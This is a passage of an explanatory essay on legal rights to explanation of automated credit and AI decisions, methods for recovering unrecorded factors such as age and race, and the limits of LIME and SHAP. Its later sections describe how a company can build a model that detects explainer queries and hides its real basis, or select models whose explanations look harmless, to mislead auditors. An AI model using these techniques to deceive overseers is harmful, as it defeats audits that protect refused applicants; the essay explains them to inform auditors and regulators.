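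The Vienna judges had suggested this arrangement partly so that a court could verify the company's account in private. The Court of Justice endorsed the handover as a way to balance interests and did not mention verification. In practice, a judge who has the formula and the relevant data would very likely notice if they did not match the explanation, or could ask an expert to check. However, the handover takes place only if the company invokes secrecy or someone else's privacy, so a company can avoid it by giving a false explanation and claiming no secrets. The person then depends on the authority choosing to use its general power under the GDPR to demand information.

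After the ruling, the judges in Vienna still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must send CK, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court.

### Credit and AI systems have their own rules

The EU has since added two more rights to explanation. One is in Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which covers most ordinary consumer loans. The other is in Article 86 of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the current wording on its page *Article 86*.

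| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
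| Content | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must answer | The controller, which may be a scoring agency | The lender | The deployer |

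The directive removes an argument that a bank could raise against a refused applicant under the GDPR. She need not show that a computer made the decision alone or that the bank drew strongly on a score, because the bank's processing only has to involve automation. She can deal with the bank instead of finding whoever built its model. She also has the right to give the bank her point of view and have it review the assessment. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because a simple phone subscription, paid for as the customer uses it, does not count as credit.

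The same directive limits what the bank may consider. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that Article 18(3) requires credit assessments to use relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate. Article 6 bars discrimination on several grounds, including age, but allows different conditions when objective criteria justify them. An applicant who learned that garden centres had counted against her could therefore ask why the bank needed that information. But she would have to learn this first, and neither the directive nor the GDPR names the factors that the bank's answer must address.

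Górski thinks a technical explanation of the model is not enough. Software might show that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, but the customer still would not know whether the lender was allowed to consider age. Górski would interpret the right to explanation as including a legal justification. This view has some merit, since people contest decisions on legal grounds. The directive requires an explanation of the whole assessment, not just the model, but does not expressly require the lender to justify the assessment's legality.

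Article 86 applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include tools for recruitment, education and public benefits as well as credit. The law firm Steptoe notes that the article excludes safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

Under its third paragraph, Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive already covers it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, similarly treats Article 86 as not applying wherever someone can get an explanation under the GDPR.

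Górski is probably right about ordinary consumer loans, but "to the extent" suggests that Article 86 still applies where other laws leave gaps. A self-employed plumber who borrows for her business is not a consumer under the directive, so she might still need Article 86 if a loan officer made the final decision. The gap is bigger in hiring. Suppose an AI system ranks 200 job applicants, and a manager reads the top 40 applications and chooses whom to interview. The manager's judgment may take the decision outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, but the decision is still based on the system's output.

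BEUC argues that courts should read "meaningful" in Article 86 as they now read it in the GDPR, by asking what people need the information for. Someone who suspects discrimination would need enough information to recognise it, and someone who wants to complain to AI supervisory authorities would need enough to spot a breach of the AI Act. This would make Article 86 a broad ex-post requirement, because the content of the explanation would depend on the complaint the person wanted to make. This reading is a reasonable extension of the Court's reasoning, but no court has had to accept it. BEUC also wants official guidelines telling deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse to explain.

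### When each right applies

The Consumer Credit Directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. A directive takes effect through national legislation, so a customer in a country that has missed that deadline generally cannot enforce Article 18(8) directly against a private bank.

Article 86 is in a stranger position because its starting date stayed the same when the rules on high-risk systems were postponed. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that they would have the right in Article 86 from 2 August 2026, the general starting date of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX,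 so the postponement did not cover it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates for the general rules and the postponed ones.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which has been postponed. In a note on the proposed amendments, the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, reasoned that no AI system counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies, although duties elsewhere in the Act, such as Article 86, may already apply. On this reading, the right in Article 86 is in force but does not yet cover any system.

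Most people will probably have to wait until 2 December 2027 to demand an explanation under Article 86. A lawyer could argue that the right already applies, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and anyone can read the list. That argument is weak, because the postponed article gives the list its legal effect and also exempts some of the systems on it.

Some people may wait longer for the right to an explanation under Article 86. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. The exemption covers all "operators", a term that includes deployers, although the European Parliament and Council discuss it mainly as relief for companies that sell AI systems. Under this wording, an employer that starts using a ranking tool in 2026 and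 never significantly changes its design may not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Neither the article nor the recital about it specifies whether retraining a model on new data counts as a change of design. Public authorities have a firm deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for their use.

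## Why can a model not answer a question nobody planned for?

European law lets a refused customer raise new questions after the decision, and Dun & Bradstreet could probably have answered CK's from figures it already held. The 61-year-old loan applicant has a harder question, because her bank's system has no record of anyone's age. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had this kind of question in mind in 2017. Their argument has four steps:

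1. In a lawsuit, the parties generally work out which factors matter only after the decision.
2. To tell whether a factor mattered, someone has to link it to the inputs that the system received. For age, this means finding out how older customers' spending differs from younger customers' spending.
3. The link has to come from examples that contain both the inputs and the factor.
4. If nobody ever recorded the factor, the system's own data contain no such examples, so nobody can answer the question from those data.

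This conclusion holds only "without additional training data". The group adds that developers can often train a proxy quickly, especially if the designers built the system to be updated. Whether developers can answer an unplanned question therefore depends largely on how much new data the answer requires and whether anyone can still get it.

A bank can anticipate a complaint about age, but people also complain about things that no statute lists. Suppose the applicant had spent three months abroad caring for her sister, and her spending in that period looked erratic. She might want to know whether the system had treated her absence as a sign of financial trouble, which no regulator would have thought to list.

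Many late questions need no new examples at all.

| What she asks later | What the bank needs |
|---|---|
| Did my debts count against me? | Her file and the model. The bank changes the debts and runs the application again. |
| Did my gambling count against me? | Her file, the model and a definition of gambling. The bank removes her payments to betting firms and runs the application again. |
| Did my age count against me? | Her file, the model and examples of customers whose spending and age are both known. |

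The Harvard argument therefore applies in full only to factors that, like age in this case, are neither among the bank's inputs nor defined in terms of them.

### Two groups of customers with identical records

An invented example shows why the missing ages matter. Suppose 100 people apply to a lender that has not recorded anyone's age. The lender refuses all fifty applicants who shop at a certain garden centre and accepts all fifty who do not. Here are two possibilities.

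| | Age group | Refused | Accepted | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The store attracts mostly older people | Over 60 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| | 60 or under | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| The store attracts all ages equally | Over 60 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| | 60 or under | 25 | 25 | 50% |

If the store attracts mostly older people, shopping there is a strong proxy for age, and the lender refuses older applicants four times as often as younger ones. If the store attracts all ages equally, the lender refuses both age groups at the same rate. The lender's records are the same either way, with fifty refused shoppers and fifty accepted non-shoppers.

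A better explanation method would not help. The lender's records and model are the same in both cases, so any program that uses only these will give the same answer in both and must be wrong in at least one.

A later sample with ages would decide the matter. Let *p* be the share of shoppers who are over sixty, and *q* the share of non-shoppers who are. Since there are fifty people in each group, the refusal rates are:

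over 60: *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

60 or under: (1 − *p*) ÷ ((1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*))

Suppose the lender phones 20 shoppers and 20 non-shoppers and finds that 16 of the shoppers and 4 of the non-shoppers are over sixty. Then *p* is about 0.8 and *q* is about 0.2, which gives refusal rates of 80% and 20%. The sample is small but fairly convincing, because if only half of all shoppers were over sixty, a random sample of 20 would include 16 or more people over sixty about once in 170 tries.

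The people in the sample need not be the original applicants, but they should resemble them. If the store's older shoppers seldom borrow money, a survey in its car park would exaggerate the effect of age.

The calculation is easy because shopping at the store completely determines the lender's decision. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, studied cases where the link can be weaker. They imagine an auditor with two datasets. One links decisions to some other variable, such as where people shop, and the other links that variable to a protected characteristic. Neither contains both the decisions and the characteristic. They prove that the auditor can calculate the exact gap between two groups from these data alone only if the shared variable perfectly predicts either the decision or the characteristic for practically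 everyone. Otherwise she can calculate only a range of possible gaps, unless she makes strong assumptions.

For example, suppose the lender refuses 25 of the 50 shoppers, and a survey shows that half of the store's shoppers are over sixty. Anywhere from none to all of the 25 refused shoppers could be over sixty. Surveying another 10,000 shoppers about their age would not narrow this range, because the survey does not record whom the lender refused.

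The range can be wide in practice too. Kallus and colleagues tried their method on 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county and income to stand in for race. The applicants had reported their race, so the true gaps in approval rates were known. The calculated ranges always contained both the true gap and zero, so an auditor could not have used them to tell whether there was any gap.

If an AI system always gives the same decision for the same inputs, the bank can collect full spending records and ages from a few hundred new people, run its model on them, and directly measure the gap in decisions between age groups. A human loan officer would have to read all those files, and she might not judge them as she would have a year ago.

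However, this only shows how the system treats older applicants as a group. The Harvard group accepts that statistical evidence cannot settle who was to blame in a particular case. To find out whether this applicant would have got the loan at forty, the bank would have to estimate how she would have spent her money at that age. New examples would help, but forty-year-olds spend in many different ways, so some versions of her younger self might get the loan and others would not.

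### How American regulators estimated race

Age is one of the easier factors to recover, since banks usually record a customer's date of birth when they check her identity. Race is harder, at least in the United States, where Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about it except for mortgages. Regulators still had to check whether car lenders and credit card companies discriminated by race, so they inferred borrowers' race afterwards from names and addresses.

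The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the method, which statisticians call Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, according to the US census. It then adjusts those shares for the neighbourhood in which the person lives. If *r* is the group, *s* the surname and *g* the area, the formula is:

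P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

In the census data, 73% of people called Smith describe themselves as non-Hispanic White. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the other 27% are all Black. Suppose a Mr Smith lives in an area that is home to 1 in every 100,000 White Americans and 10 in every 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its figure for the area gives 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 for White and 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 for Black. The estimated probability that he is Black is therefore 2.7 ÷ (0.73 + 2.7), or 79%, compared with 27% based on his surname alone.

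The CFPB tested the method on mortgage applicants who had reported their race. Of the 216,798 applications, it dropped the 12% whose surname or address it could not match. Among the rest, a randomly chosen Black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant from another group 95% of the time. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the equivalent figure was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

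The results depend heavily on how an analyst uses the probabilities. The bureau worked with them directly, but some analysts assign people to a group only if the probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, an analyst would count 8,314 Hispanic applicants in the bureau's sample, a quarter fewer than the 11,073 who had described themselves as Hispanic. About 13% of the people counted would not be Hispanic.

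*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested the method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, using a version that also takes first names into account. Assigning each voter to the most probable group was correct for 81% of voters overall, but much less accurate for Black voters than for White ones.

| Voters' own description | Classed as White | Classed as Black | Classed as another group |
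|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Black | 32% | 65% | 3% |

These errors can make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is. Random errors would shrink the gap, because each estimated group would include people from other groups. But the errors depend on where people live. *STRATA*, a 2025 paper on a rival method, notes that BISG often classifies members of minorities as White if they live in affluent neighbourhoods, and those people may also be more likely to get loans.

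*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy example to show how guessing race from neighbourhood can exaggerate a gap in approval rates. A rich neighbourhood has 70 residents of race *a* and 30 of race *b*, and a poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for race *a* and 30% for race *b*, a gap of 40 percentage points. An analyst who classed everyone in the rich neighbourhood as *a* and everyone in the poor one as *b* would report a gap of 100 points.

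Both kinds of distortion occur in real data. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that the errors made racial gaps in loan approval look 43% smaller than they were. Xin and colleagues found the opposite bias when they compared car insurance premiums for a standard driver across North Carolina. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters when the analysis used self-reported race, and $3.42 higher when it used estimated race.

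Sometimes even the direction of an estimated gap between groups is wrong. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, compared seven methods of inferring race on 267,212 pandemic loans to small businesses whose owners had reported their race. They looked at how often each group had borrowed from online "fintech" lenders. BISG and two other methods were wrong about whether Hispanic or Asian owners had used these lenders more often.

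Statisticians can correct some of this. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues developed a method called BIRDiE, which reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84% in a test on North Carolina voters. It assumes that a surname carries no further information about the outcome once the analyst knows a person's race, location and other recorded details. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that BIRDiE came within a few percentage points of the true gaps among White, Black and Hispanic owners but did worse on gaps involving Asian owners. They think this is because Asian surnames often indicate a country of origin, which may itself affect where people borrow.

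So a missing factor can be recovered afterwards, at least roughly and for large groups. But this hardly contradicts the Harvard argument, because the link between names and race came from a census in which millions of people had reported both, and no census records who has cared for a sister abroad. An estimate would also be little help with a single refusal, since a 79% probability that Mr Smith is Black does not explain why his bank turned him down.

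The errors also had legal consequences. The CFPB's estimates supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans in 2013, and critics questioned whether guesses about race could justify an action of that size. The bureau now has much less use for these estimates, because its 2026 amendments removed the effects test from Regulation B. Even before the amendments took effect, the bureau had stopped looking for unintended bias and was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Insurance regulators may continue to accept the method, since Xin and colleagues note that a draft testing framework in Colorado and guidance in New York allow for inferred race.

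### Asking a finished model about a new concept

A concept probe can work with far fewer examples than the census provides. A probe is a small program that looks for a factor people would recognise in the numbers a model computes while making a decision. In 2017, Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced a well-known version called testing with concept activation vectors. It lets someone test a finished neural network for a concept that its designers never labelled. If the bank's model is a neural network, the bank could use this method to test for age as follows.

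1. It collects spending records from, say, 150 people over sixty and 150 younger people.
2. It runs the model on each record and saves the activations, the numbers that one of the model's inner layers produces.
3. It finds the boundary that best separates the older people's activations from the younger people's. The direction that leads straight across this boundary, from younger to older, is the concept vector, *v*.
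4. For each refused applicant, it calculates whether her approval score would rise or fall if her activations moved slightly in the direction *v*.

If *h* is the approval score and *a* is her activations, the last step calculates the directional derivative ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*. A negative value means that a slightly "older" pattern of activations would lower her score. If the value is negative for 90% of refused applicants, the model probably lowers scores for signs of age. The bank should also repeat the test with people split into two groups at random, because even a meaningless split produces some direction.

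Kim and colleagues used pictures of stripes in this way to test whether a network relied on stripes to recognise zebras, without having to retrain it. A few dozen or a few hundred examples are often enough for a probe, whereas the model itself may have needed millions. Gathering "additional training data" can therefore be much easier than it sounds, and a bank that receives a complaint about age could probably collect what it needs in a few weeks.

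The probe makes the examples less of a burden to supply, but it still has to learn from people whose ages are known. It also requires access to the model's activations, so neither the applicant nor an outside auditor who can only submit applications and read the results could use it.

The concept vector may also represent something other than age. If almost everyone over sixty in the sample is retired, the bank cannot tell whether it has found age or retirement. That could matter in court, because a lender may find it easier to justify considering whether someone has a salary than how old they are. To separate the two, the bank would need examples of people still working at 65 and people who retired at 50. A probe for age would also not answer the question about caring for a sister abroad, which would need examples from people who had done something similar.

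Language models can take a new question in plain words, perhaps without any new examples, though that does not make their answers true.

### Are people any better at explaining afterwards?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare AI systems with people, who can supposedly explain a decision whenever someone asks.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Can explain a decision after making it | Give reproducible results and feel no social pressure |
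| Weaknesses | May be inaccurate and unreliable, and feel social pressure | Need engineering in advance, an explicit list of concepts and stored records |

The comparison depends on the group's stated assumption that people, while making a decision, produce and store the information they need to explain it. A doctor who gives no reasons for a diagnosis can still supply them later if the patient sues. An AI system may store no such information unless its designers built it to. Yet the group also says that people are "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain their decisions afterwards, and cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*.

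In one study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the one they thought best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, so position clearly affected their choice. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

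Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases come up with a plausible reason, much as a stranger would, rather than looking back at what happened in their minds. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only read about the situation guessed the same influences that participants reported.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in some rounds they used sleight of hand to give people the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. In the remaining cases they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the face they had rejected.

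These experiments concern quick choices with little at stake, and they do not show that people are always wrong about their reasons. A loan officer who follows written criteria and takes notes should do better. But a person can give a fluent and sincere explanation without knowing the real cause of their decision. Their answer to a question asked after the decision may therefore be less reliable than it seems, and it can mislead people in a way that an AI system's failure to answer does not.

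The difference shrinks further when the question is about an unrecorded factor. A loan officer who had refused the applicant after reading the same file, which did not mention age, could say whether she had consciously thought about it. She might remember thinking, "These look like a pensioner's accounts." People have a real advantage here because they bring a lot of general knowledge to their work, including the knowledge that older people like garden centres, and the bank's system has nothing equivalent unless someone supplies it.

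But the officer could not say from memory whether she had refused older applicants more often than younger ones over the past year. She would need their ages, just as the bank would if an AI system had made the decisions. The example of the 100 applicants works just as well with a person making the decisions. The fourth step of the Harvard argument is about missing data, so it applies to any decision-maker. Unlike people, AI systems in 2017 had very little general knowledge to fall back on, and they could be rerun.

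### Courts and reasons that arrive late

American courts are also wary of some explanations given after a decision. Under the rule from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court reviewing a federal agency's decision considers only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, barred a company's managers from converting shares they had bought during its reorganisation into shares in the new company. It based its order on earlier court rulings about the duties of people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order, and refused to uphold it on grounds the Commission had not relied on. The Commission reconsidered the case and made the same order, this time basing it on its own experience and the statute it administered. The Court upheld that order in 1947.

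The Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In September 2017 the department had ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. After a lower court found the explanation inadequate, the department issued a new memorandum in June 2018 with further reasons. The Court held that the department could explain its original reasons more fully or take a new decision, but could not defend the old decision with new reasons. It set the decision aside because the original explanation had ignored important parts of the problem.

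The rule in *Chenery* binds federal agencies, not private banks. Its purpose is to stop an agency from inventing a better justification for a decision it made on weak grounds. Nothing in the case makes it improper for the applicant to ask what the original grounds were.

Still, the cases suggest that people's ability to refine an explanation later is also a weakness. Courts distrust a human official's later explanations partly because she can always think of another reason. An agency that used an AI system could rerun it to produce evidence of what affected the original decision. But a new argument for why the refusal was sensible would be a late justification, whether a lawyer or a language model wrote it.

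### The debate over a double standard

If people explain themselves so badly, it may be unfair to expect more of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that regulators may be holding AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument and reconstructs it like this:

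1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, the worry is a mistake.

The experiments on stockings and faces lend some support to the claim that people are opaque too. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to unexplained algorithms than to unexplained human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

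The step from there to the conclusion is less convincing. If a bank's loan officers and its AI system are equally hard to understand, an applicant could reasonably want better explanations from both. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) takes roughly this position. It points out that human selection committees give rejected job applicants only broad reasons, such as unconvincing references, but argues that opaque decisions by humans and machines alike threaten people's control over their own lives. Calling for transparent AI therefore doesn't require holding it to a higher standard than humans.

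Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended a similar standard for algorithms and people, at least for now. They wanted to stop companies from hiding behind AI systems without making developers pay for explanations that the law would not demand of a person. They expected the right standard to change as the technology did.

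Holding people and models to the same standard is sensible for deciding when someone is owed an explanation, but it works less well for deciding what a company must do to prepare one. A bank can store a model's internal state and rerun its decision with different inputs at fairly low cost, but it can do neither with a loan officer. A model's bias can also affect more people, because a model that penalises spending at garden centres affects every older customer who applies to the bank, while an officer who distrusts the same spending affects only the people whose files she handles.

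## How far can explanation methods applied to a finished model be trusted?

A bank that can rerun its model still has to turn the results into reasons. When the model uses several hundred details, nobody can try every combination of changes, so developers commonly use post-hoc methods, which query a finished model and summarise how it responds. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, can each give several different explanations of the same refusal, even when all of them are calculated correctly.

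### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around a single case.

1. The program makes many copies of the application and changes some details in each.
2. It runs the bank's model on every copy.
3. It counts copies that are close to the original more heavily than distant ones.
4. It finds the simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, that best matches the bank's results. The weights in this formula are the explanation.

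Suppose a bank refuses customers who have both high debts and a short employment history, and accepts everyone else. A refused customer has both problems. LIME can try four versions of her application: with both problems, with only the debts, with only the short history, and with neither. If all four count equally, the best formula is:

refusal score = −¼ + ½ × (high debts) + ½ × (short employment history)

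Each bracket is 1 if the customer has that problem and 0 if she does not. The formula gives this customer ¾, although the bank's result is 1 (a refusal). It gives ¼ to someone with only one problem, whom the bank would accept. No weighted sum can match the bank's rule exactly and also treat the two problems alike. If each problem removed from a copy halves how much that copy counts, both weights rise from a half to two-thirds. Somebody has to choose this setting, because the bank's rule does not determine it. Researchers have proposed sensible defaults.

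Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in 2017. It adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the refused customer's result and that of a comparison customer, called the baseline. The program replaces the baseline's details with the refused customer's one at a time and records how much each change moves the result. Because the order of the changes affects these amounts, it averages them over all possible orders.

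| Baseline customer | Effect of each step if debts change first | Effect of each step if employment changes first | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debts, long employment | Debts 0, employment 1 | Employment 0, debts 1 | Debts ½, employment ½ |
| High debts, long employment | Debts 0, employment 1 | Employment 1, debts 0 | Debts 0, employment 1 |

Both rows are mathematically correct. The general formula for the share of input *j* is:

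Φⱼ = the sum, over every set *J* of inputs that leaves out *j*, of [|*J*|! × (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! ÷ *d*!] × [*v*(*J* with *j* added) − *v*(*J*)]

Here *d* is the number of inputs, |*J*| is the number of inputs in *J*, and *v*(*J*) is the average result when the inputs in *J* have the customer's values and the rest have baseline values. With two inputs, each fraction is ½. The share for debts is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½ in the first row, and ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0 in the second.

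In practice the baseline is usually a group of people, called the reference dataset. If 80 of 100 comparison customers have high debts and long employment, and the other 20 have low debts and long employment, debts get 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.1 and employment gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9.

Giving the customer's debts a share of zero can badly mislead her. Paying them off would have been enough to get the loan, whichever baseline the bank used. But if her letter attributed the refusal entirely to her employment history, she would probably leave her debts alone and wait several years in the same job.

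American lenders already make this choice of baseline under Regulation B. When a scoring system adds up points, an input's SHAP value is the customer's points for that input minus the reference group's average. The two methods the CFPB accepts for finding the principal reasons both use this calculation, with different baselines. SHAP extends it to models without a points table, and the main reason can still change with the comparison group.

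### When the bank would rather not explain

The choice of baseline would matter less if everyone wanted the most useful answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a team looking for faults in its own model, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. Explaining a refused loan is adversarial because the bank knows the customer may use the explanation against it.

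Researchers tested how much freedom the explainer has, using standard software and ordinary models on public data about income, credit and health. They did not rig the models, and they compared the results of choices that a company could easily defend.

| What the explainer can choose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Four methods explained the same model's prediction of the same person's income | One version of SHAP gave age a large share, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, gave the most weight to capital gains |
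| Which counterfactual to report | A search for changes that would reverse a prediction of credit risk | More than 100 for each person |
| The model, when reporting counterfactuals | Two credit models with accuracies of 76% and 74% | Fewer than half of the first model's counterfactuals also worked on the second |
| The model, when using SHAP | Two models of how diabetes would progress, which agreed on 94% of patients | The SHAP values could differ even for a patient on whom both models agreed |
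| The reference dataset | Invented data on two groups of people | Switching from one group to everybody moved almost all the credit from one input to the other |

The comparisons between models are weaker evidence against the methods than they may seem. A faithful method should give different explanations for two models that work differently, even when they reach the same result. Bordt and colleagues are mainly worried that the bank picks the model. If two models had similar accuracy, the bank could choose the one with the more convenient explanations, and an examiner would find it hard to object.

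In another test, the researchers trained a linear model to diagnose breast cancer, then trained it again on random diagnoses. Accuracy fell from 96% to 36%, but the SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything sensible.

Most of this evidence is charts of individual cases. The researchers showed the first few cases in each test set to show they had not picked the worst ones, but they did not measure how often a different method would change the reasons in a refusal letter. Krishna and colleagues also documented conflicts between methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which first appeared in 2022. It is fairly safe to conclude that a bank often has several defensible explanations to choose from, but not that it can always find one that hides a particular factor.

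### Would an examiner need the explanation at all?

To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to submit applications and see the resulting decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do this should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. If she suspects discrimination, she can submit applications she chooses herself and compare the decisions for different groups. With the source code and training data, she could rule out a rigged explanation program, but she still could not determine which of several honestly produced explanations was correct.

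This is good advice for a regulator investigating discrimination, but explanations are still useful. A customer who has been refused credit cannot query the bank's model, and she needs reasons to correct an error in her file or apply again. A false explanation can also be an offence in itself. Regulation B requires lenders to describe the factors they actually scored, and an examiner who compared only approval rates would miss refusal letters that gave false reasons.

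Bordt and colleagues also accept that an examiner's own tests may look much like an explanation method. They care that the examiner designs and runs the tests. A regulator could therefore calculate SHAP values herself, using a baseline she chose, without giving the bank any of the freedom that worries Bordt and colleagues. She could, for example, compare a refused customer with accepted customers who have the same income.

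### How to mislead on purpose

LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on invented customers. Many of these look odd because the program mixes details from different people, such as a teenager's income, a surgeon's mortgage and a pensioner's travel card. A company can therefore go further than picking a convenient method and build a model that recognises such records and treats them differently from real ones.

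Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a company can hide the real basis of its model's decisions from these two explanation methods. Suppose a bank's model counts spending at garden centres against customers. The bank adds a second program that detects artificial records and scores them on income alone. LIME and SHAP test the model mostly on artificial records, so their explanations show income as the only factor, while the bank still refuses the same real customers as before. A year later, Slack and colleagues showed that a company can manipulate counterfactual explanations too.

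An auditor who changes one detail of an application at a time could be fooled in the same way if her altered applications look artificial. She would do better to use whole files from real customers or realistic altered ones. Reviewing the source code might also reveal the second program.

Code review helps less against what Sharma and colleagues called "X hacking" in a 2024 paper. A developer uses automated tools to build many models of similar accuracy and keeps one whose explanations look harmless. There is no hidden program to find, because the bank does use that model and the explanation is an accurate output of a standard method. The examiner would need to know which models the developer rejected and why.

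These demonstrations show what a company could do, but none shows that a lender has done it. Because this is possible, a regulator should not take a clean SHAP report from the company under investigation as proof that the model ignores a factor.

### Honest explanations can also tell people too little

Much of this evidence is several years old, and the main change since then is that researchers no longer blame the problem only on bad motives. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that LIME-style explanations, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals can leave a customer knowing nothing new about how a complex model treats other cases, even if the explainer is honest and the calculation is exact.

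Their definition starts with what the customer knows, which is that the bank refused her and perhaps roughly what type of model it uses. Many models of that type would have refused her, and these form the set *F*(predict). The explanation she receives rules some of them out, leaving a smaller set, *F*(explain). The explanation is informative if it also narrows down how the bank might decide other cases. Formally, for a random sample *S* of other possible customers, there must be some chance that the models in *F*(explain) can produce fewer patterns of decisions on *S* than those in *F*(predict).

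For example, the letter to the 61-year-old applicant told her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. A detailed enough decision tree, a model that sorts customers through a series of yes-or-no questions, could approve her at exactly £45,000 and refuse her just above and below, so she cannot rely on the natural assumption that £46,000 would do as well. If the bank may be using a tree of any size, the letter tells her only about one imaginary customer. The same holds for SHAP. Collecting more letters does not help, because a large enough tree can fit any finite number of them.

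The result changes if the customer knows that the model has limited complexity. For example, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals become informative for decision trees with a fixed maximum depth. A counterfactual is also informative for any model if it is the closest change that works, because the customer then knows that every smaller change would fail. Wachter and colleagues had this "closest possible world" in mind in 2017, but the search programs that companies use are not guaranteed to find it.

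The theorem's test is strict because it counts only what the customer can conclude with certainty. An applicant who assumes that £46,000 is enough will probably be right about most real lenders. Passing the test doesn't mean much, though, since an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out very little. Günther and colleagues have proved the result only for data in tables, so it does not cover explanations that a language model writes in its own words. The theorem does show that an honest bank should say which cases its explanation covers.

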